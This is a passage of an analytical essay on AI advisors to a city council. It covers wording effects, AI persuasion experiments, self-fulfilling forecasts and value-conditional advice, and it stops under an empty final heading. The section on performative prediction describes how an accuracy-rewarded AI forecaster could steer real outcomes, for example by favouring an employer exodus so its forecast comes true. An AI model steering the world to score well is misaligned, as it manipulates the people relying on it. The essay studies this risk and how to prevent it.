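Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, make a deeper objection. Two statements can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. Suppose C is some fact that matters to the decision, such as job losses being unusually high for a raise of this size, and speakers are more likely to use wording A when C is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who hears A should then become more confident of C:

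P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / [P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)]

If a listener starts out thinking C is 50% likely, and speakers use the wording 80% of the time when C is true and 40% of the time when it is false, hearing the wording should raise the listener's probability for C to 67%.

Sher and McKenzie found that speakers do choose words this way. In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% gave the number of black rolls if the die had one black side and five white, but only 36% did if it had five black sides and one white. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected, and listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, people read full descriptions of the disease programs, said which they preferred and then described them for a committee. Of those who preferred the certain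 option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording worked as an implicit recommendation. Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence strong for simple proportions but preliminary for risky choices like the disease problem.

So a council member who reacts to "2,000 people lose their jobs" may be reasoning well, if the advisor chose those words because 2,000 is a lot. But an AI advisor might have used them because they are common in its training text, or because the question mentioned job losses. The wording would then be no evidence that the loss is large, though the member could reasonably take it that way. The advisor should say explicitly how the expected loss compares with losses after similar raises elsewhere.

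### Is any wording neutral?

A single short sentence probably can't give equal emphasis to both sides of a forecast, since a sentence about people who keep their jobs draws attention away from those who don't. In *Rational framing effects*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) describes frames as making one dimension of a decision especially salient. Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where the nearer of two mountains can look taller. A council can correct for this by reading both versions of the forecast, much as a climber can by looking from a second place.

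Even in a pair, one version has to come first. The advisor could print the gains first in half of the council's copies and the losses first in the rest, which balances the order across the council but not for any one member. A pair can also lead members to think that only two things matter, when some of them care about prices or hours.

Some wordings are still less slanted than others. A sentence that gives both groups, both amounts and the range leaves much less room for framing than either half alone.

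### Experiments with AI summaries and chatbots

The framing research above mostly used short, artificial problems. Several recent experiments test whether AI-written text has similar effects when nobody is lying.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of latent bias, a slant in a model's answers that nobody prompted for. They had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or factually accurate ones by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted for a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to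 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (d = 0.14). If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time. The deliberately liberal summaries had twice the effect (d = 0.28), and the conservative ones moved opinion right about as much as the default ones moved it left (d = −0.13).

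The default result is fragile, since it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and further analysis gave moderate support for no effect within each group. Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline, so the experiment shows that the two sources affect readers differently but can't show how much of the difference comes from GPT-4o's slant and how much from Wikipedia's.

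Emphasis had a larger effect in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 2,004 Americans saw a mock search results page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Compared with no summary, the benefit summaries made attitudes more favorable (d = 0.25) and the harm summaries made them less favorable (d = 0.27), although the summaries added no information. The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, and only the harm summaries had a clear effect on either.

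Xu and colleagues also tested order by placing the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The top position strengthened the summary's effect on attitudes, mainly for the harm summaries (d = 0.17), but made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support. The summary's emphasis mattered more than its position. Some of the material contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterward, so the results don't reflect accurate text alone.

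*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the council's choice because it concerned a budget. Participants discussed US defense spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for less spending, one argued for more and one stayed neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for defense spending fell by 0.44 points among people who talked to the bot arguing for less, rose by 0.18 with the bot arguing for more and fell by 0.25 with the neutral bot. Only the bot arguing for more spending had an effect significantly different from the neutral bot's.

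Wise and colleagues present this as a test of value framing alone, but they instructed both slanted bots to convince the user, so it also tested persuasion. They analyzed only 336 of the 514 people they recruited, because the rest dropped out or didn't finish. Their figures give little support to the backfire effect they report, in which people held their views more firmly when a bot appealed to values they didn't share. Among conservatives, 34% wanted more spending after talking to the bot that argued for less, compared with 26% after talking to the neutral bot. That is a difference of three people, because each group had only 35.

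A bot's choice of sources can influence people more than its tone. In an August 2026 experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an AI gave people information for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Its tone was either neutral or heavily flattering. The slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

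This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic. But people who trusted AI more were more swayed by Xu and colleagues' summaries and less swayed by the other study's slanted information about ranked-choice voting. A council therefore shouldn't assume that its AI skeptics are harder to sway.

### When more facts persuade more

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests that sticking to facts does not keep an AI from persuading people. In the study, 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random.

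Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't assign the number of claims directly, so this figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between strategies.

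Accuracy fell when a model was told to use facts. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right with that instruction and 78% without it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive.

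In these results, the most persuasive models were the ones whose output looked most like a briefing. This undermines the common distinction between informing people with facts and persuading them with stories and emotional appeals. Weber's warning about letting facts speak for themselves applies here. An advisor that gave the council twelve true findings about lost jobs and two about higher pay would be campaigning, whatever its intentions.

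It can still be legitimate for facts to change minds. A council member who supports the raise because she learned that total pay will almost certainly rise has been informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which participants learned as much about political issues from talking to an AI as from searching the internet themselves. The problem arises when someone else selects facts to support a conclusion, or when a model's habits skew the selection toward one without anyone noticing.

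It is hard to say how much any of this would affect a real council. Shu and colleagues tested two events, Xu and colleagues four health topics, and Wise and colleagues a single budget question. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may write differently. Most of the studies measured opinions once, right after the reading or conversation, though Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Participants were paid to answer alone, whereas council members argue with opponents who can point out what a briefing left out. Those arguments might weaken the effects, but none of these experiments tested that.

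### Steps for the advisor

The advisor should give both groups and both amounts in the same sentence: "About 98,000 workers would keep their jobs and gain an average of 3,000 dollars a year, and about 2,000 would lose their jobs and an average of 32,000 dollars a year." Mandel found that complete descriptions removed the framing effect, but DeKay found that some of it remained.

**The council can use a fixed template.** It can decide in advance which results appear, in what order, with what rounding and under what headings, and use the same form for every policy. Sher and McKenzie's argument gives a reason to expect this to work. If the advisor would use the same words whether or not C was true, P(A | C) equals P(A | not C), and the council can't infer anything about C from the wording. The results on emphasis and placement in search summaries also suggest that these choices shouldn't be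 left to the advisor. None of the experiments here tested a template directly, and any slant in the template would appear in every report.

**Showing the whole distribution** lets readers see what a headline based on one convenient cutoff leaves out. For the wage forecast, the advisor could report a 21% chance that the number of jobs rises, a 29% chance that it falls by up to 2,000, a 29% chance that it falls by 2,000 to 4,000 and a 21% chance that it falls by more. The closest evidence for this approach is indirect. Readers understood the IPCC's probability terms better when the numerical ranges appeared beside them. A chart can still mislead if, for example, only the losses are in red.

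The template should limit how many findings the advisor may add for each side, and the advisor should check every one. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a good reason to set a limit, but they come from models that were trying to persuade, so we don't know whether equal numbers would make a briefing balanced. Equal numbers can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. If nine good studies point one way and one points the other, the advisor should report that count instead of choosing one study from each side.

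## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

Even if the advisor words its forecast carefully, employers may act on it. If some businesses leave the city because of a forecast that businesses will leave, the forecast has helped cause the departures it predicted. More data won't always solve this problem, because there may be several different forecasts that would each come true if published.

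### Forecasts that fulfill or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, a sound bank fails because depositors come to believe it is failing and withdraw their money. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) explains that Merton meant beliefs that start out false, and that he applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. People now use the term for any forecast that helps make itself true.

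A self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. If forecasters predict a surge of Covid cases, officials may impose social distancing and prevent it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reactions like these make it impossible to forecast the economy accurately in public.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can still be correct if it allows for the reaction to it. The forecaster has to look for a fixed point, a number that will be correct after people have read it and reacted. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election forecasts, which can lead voters to switch to the leading side or to the losing one.

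*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains Simon's argument with a drawing of a square. The published forecast runs from 0% to 100% along the bottom, and the resulting true chance runs up the side. The forecast is correct where the two are equal, along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a correct public forecast.

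The proof that a correct public forecast exists assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Real decisions often break this assumption. Suppose the council will offer employers tax relief if the published chance of their leaving is above 30%. The true chance is 10% with the relief and 40% without it. No published number can then be correct, because publishing 30% or less makes the true chance 40%, and anything higher makes it 10%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a correct public forecast may also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

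Randomizing can get around the jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who randomizes can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average. In the tax example, the advisor would publish 30% two-thirds of the time and slightly over 30% the rest of the time, and employers would leave in 30% of cases. That might satisfy someone who makes thousands of similar forecasts, but the council gets only one, and it would be off by 10 or 20 points.

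### Three correct forecasts

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct, which is a different problem from having no correct forecast. Suppose the council asks for the chance that a wave of employers leaves the city if the raise passes. Employers share suppliers and customers, so each has more reason to leave if it expects the others to go. Suppose the true chance is 10% if the published forecast is below 30%, and 90% if the forecast is above 70%. Between 30% and 70%, the true chance rises two percentage points for each point the forecast rises.

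| Published chance | True chance once published | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 60% | 0.2425 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

A forecast of 10%, 50% or 90% would match the actual probability once the advisor published it. On average, 50% would get a worse Brier score than 10% or 90%, which would tie. Anyone who chooses between 10% and 90% is therefore deciding whether the employers will probably stay, and needs a reason other than accuracy.

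The 50% forecast is also unstable. If the advisor publishes 51%, the true chance becomes 52%. If it corrects the forecast to 52%, the true chance becomes 54%, and further corrections lead to 58%, 66%, 82% and finally 90%. Starting from 49%, the same honest procedure ends at 10%. A two-point difference in the first draft, which might come only from rounding, would determine whether the city probably keeps its employers.

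### What accuracy rewards

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem in machine learning as performative prediction, in which a model's predictions influence the data that developers use to judge it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such a model can score well either by learning, which means predicting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

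Proper scoring rules don't prevent steering. In the table, an advisor gets a slightly better score for publishing 55%, which it knows is wrong, than for publishing 50%, which is correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, some proper scoring rules can keep the error arbitrarily small, but they penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

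Their special rules would still favor either the highest or the lowest of several self-fulfilling forecasts. The ordinary Brier score also tends to favor extreme forecasts, and 10% and 90% tie only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the true chance rose to 95% instead of 90% when employers expected an exodus, the expected score for publishing 95% would be 0.0475, about half the score for 10%. An advisor that cared only about accuracy would then prefer the exodus, even if it had no view about wages or employers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same worry about an AI that maximizes its long-term accuracy, since it could improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable.

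These results come from proofs and small simulations. They show that a forecaster can have an incentive to steer outcomes, but how strongly real AI forecasters respond to it is unknown. A forecaster trained only on questions about the past has no such incentive, because nobody acted on the forecasts it made in training. The incentive appears when developers train or select a model using events that its published forecasts could have influenced.

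Many developers retrain their models on new data, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers some reassurance about this practice. Part of an outcome may not depend on the model. When a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, for example, the video's quality affects the outcome regardless of the prediction. Hardt proves that if training includes a large enough penalty on big predictions, repeated retraining settles on the direction of that independent part, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. In the simplest case, this is enough to rank videos correctly. But the penalty also shrinks the predictions. With a penalty of 1 in Hardt's formula, outcomes average twice what the model predicts, which is a problem for a council that needs a probability it can take at face value.

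### One model, many readers

The reaction to a forecast depends on how many people see it. Suppose that employers who don't see the advisor's forecast behave as they would if it were 50%, and that the true chance is an average across the two groups, weighted by their size. If a tenth of employers see the forecast, it comes true only if it is 50%. If 60% see it, a forecast of 26%, 50% or 74% would come true. With many separate forecasters, each would reach few employers and their errors would partly cancel. A single AI model that answers millions of people could give most of the city's employers the same number in the same week.

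Some evidence suggests that AI answers change what people do, and the best of it comes from stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* finds that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% while ChatGPT was down. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also concludes from outages that ChatGPT influences trading, and finds that this makes share prices more informative in the long run. A drop in volume shows only that people use the tool, but WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow the AI's assessments of stocks soon after ChatGPT's release, and stopped following them during outages. A professor at CUHK Business School is more skeptical, arguing that AI mostly reflects market sentiment, though he accepts that people who act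 on its answers could push prices up.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested the feedback directly. In one experiment, 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's prediction policy never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to it. The increase came from the version that always predicted two boxes. An observer could easily have concluded that the AI was getting better at understanding people. The game was artificial, and employers deciding whether to move have much more at stake and many other sources of advice.

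The confusion matters for anyone who evaluates forecasters. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. If the advisor publishes 90% and the employers leave, the council can't tell from the result whether they would have left without the forecast.

A forecast's influence on the outcome can be useful. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, began as an observation and became a plan that chipmakers shared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than the forecast. It also argues that forecasts of advanced AI attract money and talent in a similar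 way.

### What the advisor could do

The simplest response is to keep the forecast private. This suits a company deciding where to open a shop better than it suits a council that votes in public. In the council's case, workers have as much claim to the forecast as employers do. Secrecy may also fail, since an employer could ask the same AI model the same question.

The advisor could instead publish what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads such a forecast knows its premise is false. The objection is right when people react strongly to what they read, although such a forecast can still be a useful starting point.

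It is often better to make the forecast conditional on how people react to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that the forecast then has a single correct answer again, if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. Forecasters can say how many Covid cases to expect with social distancing and how many without it, and both numbers stay true whatever officials do after reading them. The council's advisor might write, "If the largest employers commit to staying, the chance of a wave of departures is about 10%. If they announce that they are leaving, it is about 90%." The council can then seek those commitments before the vote.

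Ordinary scoring rules still fail here, because a forecaster can influence which condition comes about. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring two AI predictors against each other, so that one gains only what the other loses. The paper proves that neither predictor then benefits from making the world easier to predict, and confirms this in a toy environment. Boeken and colleagues add that a correct forecast need not lead to a good outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about medicine. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients may die, which would make the model look accurate.

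Publishing the whole reaction curve would show the council all three self-fulfilling forecasts, but the curve describes how employers react to a single number, and they might react differently to a chart. Listing every chance that could result, from 10% to 90%, would give the council little information. Heitzig proposes a range chosen by a fixed rule, so that the AI has nothing left to choose. Under certain assumptions, one end of the range is the chance if the advisor gives no answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling forecast reached by repeatedly correcting that number for employers' reactions. If the chance with no answer were 40%, corrections would lead to 30% and then 10%, so the advisor would report 10% to 40%. A second version of the rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and would give 10% to 90%. Heitzig admits that choosing between the versions is a real decision. The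 first leaves out a future in which most employers leave, which the council would probably want to know about.

Someone could also choose among the self-fulfilling forecasts openly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a LawZero design in which separate code, rather than the predictor, makes this choice using written criteria that people can audit. One possible criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. That works well for a bank run, which almost nobody wants, but less well for a contested future, where people disagree about what counts as harm. In that case, whoever is accountable for the decision should choose. The council could legitimately prefer the future in which employers stay. But if it published "10%" without mentioning that 90% would have been equally accurate, it would be using the forecast to manage employers' behavior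 while appearing only to inform them. The conditional forecast avoids this, so it is the best default when the advisor knows how people would react to a forecast.

### How often this matters

Almost any forecast about people could affect them a little. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the definition of performative prediction covers a great many situations, many of which have simpler practical solutions than the specialized methods. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests judging each case by how strongly the prediction changes its surroundings and how serious the change would be.

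The advisor can gauge the strength of the reaction by estimating how far the true chance would move if the published chance rose by ten points. If it would always move less than ten points, a continuous reaction has exactly one fixed point, so nobody has to choose between several. If it would move one point, the advisor can usually ignore the reaction, and its forecast will be off by about one point for every ten points by which it differs from what readers expected.

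Most of the council's forecast probably belongs in that last group. A restaurant owner decides whether to cut a shift by looking at her own costs and customers, and reading that the city has a 34% chance of losing more than 3,000 low-paid jobs gives her little reason to change her mind. Strong reactions are more likely when people see the forecast in time to act, trust it, and benefit from guessing what others will do, as with bank runs, shortages and waves of business departures. Forecasts about epidemics and traffic can also produce strong reactions, but these make the predicted outcome less likely. Such cases are a minority of the questions people ask an AI advisor, but they include some where a wrong forecast would do the most damage.

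## Giving advice that depends on stated values

After reading the forecast, the council may still ask the advisor whether to pass the raise. The forecast alone isn't enough to answer that. The advisor could refuse to answer, answer using values nobody gave it, or give conditional advice of the form "if you rank these aims this way, this option serves them best".

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, defends conditional advice by distinguishing between presupposing a value and promoting it. An advisor who works out which policy would do most for the poorest workers presupposes a concern for them, but doesn't urge anyone to share it. Carrier also lets advisors accept an aim from whoever commissions the advice, as when a government asks climate scientists how to meet a target it has already set.

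He thinks refusing to engage with values makes advice useless. In 2001, Germany's Radiation Protection Commission declined to recommend lower limits on cell-phone radiation as a precaution, because it considered the desirable level of protection a political question. It could have given conditional advice instead, working out which limits would suit a government that wanted protection against unproven risks and which would suit one that didn't.

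### The wage case under three aims

Suppose the council can keep the minimum wage at 15 dollars, raise it to 20, or raise it to 20 and create a fund, paid for by better-off taxpayers, that gives each worker who loses a job the full 32,000 dollars a year. Assume the fund doesn't change how many jobs employers cut. The council defines the worst-off as the lowest-paid tenth of the 100,000 workers, and the advisor expects all 2,000 job losses to fall on that tenth. The table compares both versions of the raise with keeping the minimum at 15 dollars.

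| First aim | Raise alone | Raise with fund | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most total pay | 230 million dollars more a year | 230 million dollars more a year | Either version of the raise |
| Fewest job losses | 2,000 fewer jobs | 2,000 fewer jobs | Keep 15 dollars |
| Best position for the worst-off | They lose 40 million dollars a year | They gain 24 million dollars a year | Raise with fund |

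The advice on whether to raise the wage reverses when the council's aim changes. It can also reverse when the aim stays the same but the list of options changes. If the fund were not on the list, a council that put the worst-off first should keep the 15-dollar wage.

However the council ranks these three aims, it should add the fund if it raises the wage, because the fund helps the worst-off without changing total pay or jobs. But low taxes are not among the three aims, and a member who cares most about them would reject the fund. It would cost 64 million dollars a year at the mean forecast, and about 166 million if the city lost 5,200 jobs, the bad end of the 80% interval.

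Rankings are also crude, since a member who puts jobs first probably wouldn't give up unlimited pay to save one job. The raise adds 230 million dollars in total pay and eliminates 2,000 jobs, which is 115,000 dollars for each job. The advisor could therefore cover every way of weighing these two aims by writing: "Keep 15 dollars if you would give up more than 115,000 dollars a year of low-paid workers' total pay to save one job, and pass the raise if you would give up less."

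### How far an advisor should go

In *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, Roussos (2023) calls a common picture of expert advice the "neutral advisor ideal". It combines the value-free ideal with a division of labor in which experts inform and officials decide. Roussos points out that, besides supplying facts and probabilities, real advisors raise alarms, define problems and propose policies, and values can enter at each stage.

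In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke described four stances an advisor can take. Roussos explains them with Pielke's example of helping someone choose a restaurant. A pure scientist hands over research on nutrition. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is. An issue advocate argues for one restaurant, and an honest broker describes all the relevant ones and leaves the choice open.

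A science arbiter would tell the council about the 79% chance of a net job loss if asked. An honest broker would also bring up the fund, even if nobody had thought of it. Pielke thinks the two less engaged stances suit decisions where people agree on values and uncertainty is low. The wage decision meets neither condition. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political position as science.

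Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, go further than the honest broker model. They want advisors to act as mapmakers who chart several policy pathways, each consisting of aims, means and consequences, while policymakers navigate. The main difference is that policymakers may reconsider their aims after seeing the consequences of pursuing them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. Its taxes and subsidies lead to large-scale farming of crops for fuel, which could raise food prices and even increase emissions as farmers clear land. The government then has to add food security to its aims, and it may reconsider the 2°C limit. Once a policy is in force, researchers study its actual effects and revise the map.

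Carrier thinks an honest broker can respect the value-free ideal, while Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject the idea that research can keep facts free of values. But in practice, both approaches would give the council several options, each based on different aims. The mapmaking model adds a useful step, in which the advisor shows the consequences and then asks whether the council's aims have changed.

### Whose value judgment it is

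Economists usually classify conditional advice by whose values it expresses. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Mongin (2006) describes the received view that an economist's statement is normative if the economist attaches their own value judgment to it, and positive otherwise. On this view, "the raise is best if total pay comes first" is positive, because the council supplies the value.

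Weber thought a scholar could reconstruct a typical trade unionist's values as a consistent system without endorsing any of them. Mongin doubts that the test works, because logic can show that two commitments conflict, but not which one to drop or how to fill the gaps. A scholar might keep the values he shares and discard the others. An AI advisor would face the same choice if a council member said that jobs come first and also that nobody should work for less than a living wage. It should ask her which matters more.

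Thick terms such as "poverty" cause a different problem because they describe and evaluate at the same time. If an economist sincerely states that people with enough food, schooling and health care "do not live in a state of poverty", the statement is therefore both positive and normative on the received view.

The test can also give odd results. Mongin imagines an economist who reports that Muslims in East London consider eating pork despicable, and that this affects pork sales there. The economist adds that he agrees with them, perhaps to warn readers of a possible bias. Under the received view, this disclosure would make his factual report normative.

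Mongin also disputes the claim that economists take ends as given. Monetarists recommended that central banks expand the money supply at a fixed rate, but they spent most of their effort defending that goal rather than explaining how to reach it. Their case weighed lasting inflation against temporary gains in employment. Mongin is glad that nobody stopped the debate on the grounds that economists must not judge ends. He concludes that economists rightly make many value judgments, some of them hard to spot or to separate from facts.

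Conditional advice is still defensible despite these objections, but the person whose values it assumes should confirm them, and the advisor should define any thick terms.

### Which values to show

Five aims can be ranked in 120 orders, even before they are weighted. An AI advisor could calculate the best option for each order, but no council would read all the results. It could instead report only the points where the recommendation changes, such as the 115,000-dollar threshold. This works well for two aims but less well for five, because each aim's threshold then depends on the weights of the others.

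Someone also has to decide which aims and options to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other affected people in the selection and making sure it reflects the main political disputes. Carrier wants the set of options to be even-handed as a whole. Both suggestions reduce the danger of bias, but someone must still judge whether to include, for instance, abolishing the minimum wage. An AI advisor can at least make it easy for any member to add an aim or an option.

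People often work out what they value while learning the facts. A council member who puts jobs first may change her mind if she learns that most of the lost jobs are ones people leave within months anyway. Advice based on her original ranking would be out of date. Edenhofer and Kowarsch build this learning into their model, but it gives the advisor more influence, because what the advisor emphasizes and the order in which the facts are presented can affect which aims people end up with. The council could record each member's ranking before and after the briefing, so that members could check whether they had learned something or merely responded to the presentation.

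### Whose values to use

An advisor has to make some choices, such as how to treat a borderline study, before it has a ranking. If it needs values to make them, it could use those of the user, the public or accountable officials.

The user's values are the natural basis for advice when the decision mainly affects the user, but a poorer one when a council member asks for an analysis that the whole council will rely on.

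The philosopher Andrew Schroeder proposes that scientists use the public's values instead of their own. This would protect people from an expert's unusual views, but it requires finding out what the public wants in enough detail to be useful. The public may also be wrong, and Schroeder distinguishes democratic values from the ethically best ones.

Roussos sets out an argument for using officials' values. Policy in a democracy should respond to the people's values, and voters chose officials to represent them rather than experts, whose values may be quite different. But the council's members disagree, so there is no official set of values until they vote. The advisor should therefore give conditional advice before the vote. Afterward, it can treat the aim the council adopted as a commission and help with the details. A survey of residents before the vote would also be useful, particularly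 for people whom no member represents well.

A different democratic argument favors keeping such values out of research altogether. Roussos summarizes the argument as Liam Kofi Bright reconstructed it in 2018 from the work of the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. In an 1898 essay, Du Bois held that society supports science to get information that can guide policy in a democracy. Science can serve that purpose only if the public trusts it enough to permit the research and act on the results. In Bright's reading, that trust requires scientists to seek only the truth in their research. The argument therefore recommends value-free research as the way to make science useful for social reform.

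Much depends on the claim about trust, which is empirical. The public might trust an advisor that openly uses the council's values as much as one that claims to use none. Carrier expects offering policies for rival aims to strengthen trust, but he presents no test of this. Du Bois's argument is most persuasive against an advisor that quietly promotes a good cause, since opponents of the cause would stop listening if they found out.

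### Can anyone hand over their values?

In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) argues that proposals like Schroeder's assume that people can state their values in a form a scientist can use, or that scientists can state the public's values for them. Winsberg thinks both are practically impossible, because the values that guide a decision are precise weights on all its possible consequences.

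He imagines asking an expert whether you can cross the street before a truck arrives. Telling the expert to err on the side of safety doesn't help unless you also say by how much. He makes the same point about COVID-19 models. The modelers all wanted to prevent disease, but they disagreed about how much that mattered compared with avoiding other harms, such as lost schooling. People who want a vaccination model to include race would need to say how much overall health they would give up to reduce racial disparities.

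Winsberg's main example is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa, in which researchers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. Using ten groups would have shown whether the policy took money from the poorest tenth to the benefit of the next tenth. Someone who considered that a terrible outcome would want ten groups, while someone who cared mostly about preventing deaths might prefer five, to avoid distracting from the policy's benefits. A model contains many such choices, and researchers may not know how much their values influenced each one, because every choice combines beliefs and values.

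He sees more promise in having members of the public make these choices with scientists, but admits that scientists would have to explain the options and could slant the explanation.

Winsberg is right that nobody can transfer a complete set of values, but a recommendation often requires much less. A member who would give up 20,000 dollars of total pay to save a job and one who would give up 90,000 should both prefer the raise to keeping 15 dollars. In reply to an earlier version of Winsberg's argument, Carrier also wrote that researchers can often identify and state the value judgments in a model. Winsberg's objection is stronger against choices hidden inside the forecast. The advisor can try the reasonable alternatives to those choices and report any that would change its recommendation.

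### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the October 29, 2026 revision rests on five values: models should be honest and open, show care, respect people's agency, minimize harm and stay faithful to what people intend. It also changes some default behaviors.

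Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed contested questions. One had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes as a rule to represent significant viewpoints fairly without taking an editorial stance. The rule didn't require neutrality on every question, since OpenAI's sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

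As a reason for restraint, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company also has its own interest, since its *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one goal.

OpenAI has tried something like Schroeder's approach too. It asked people in the United States, Mexico, South Africa, India and other countries to review model responses to questions where the ideal answer may be subjective, and compared their views with its own principles. But the company selected the questions and responses, so it still decided which alternatives people saw.

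The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with opposing views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It may decline to share its view if asked. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people find the answer unwelcome.

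Conditional advice fits both companies' rules. But a model can follow a rule against volunteering opinions and still favor one aim when it answers "What should I do?"

### Advice when nobody states a value

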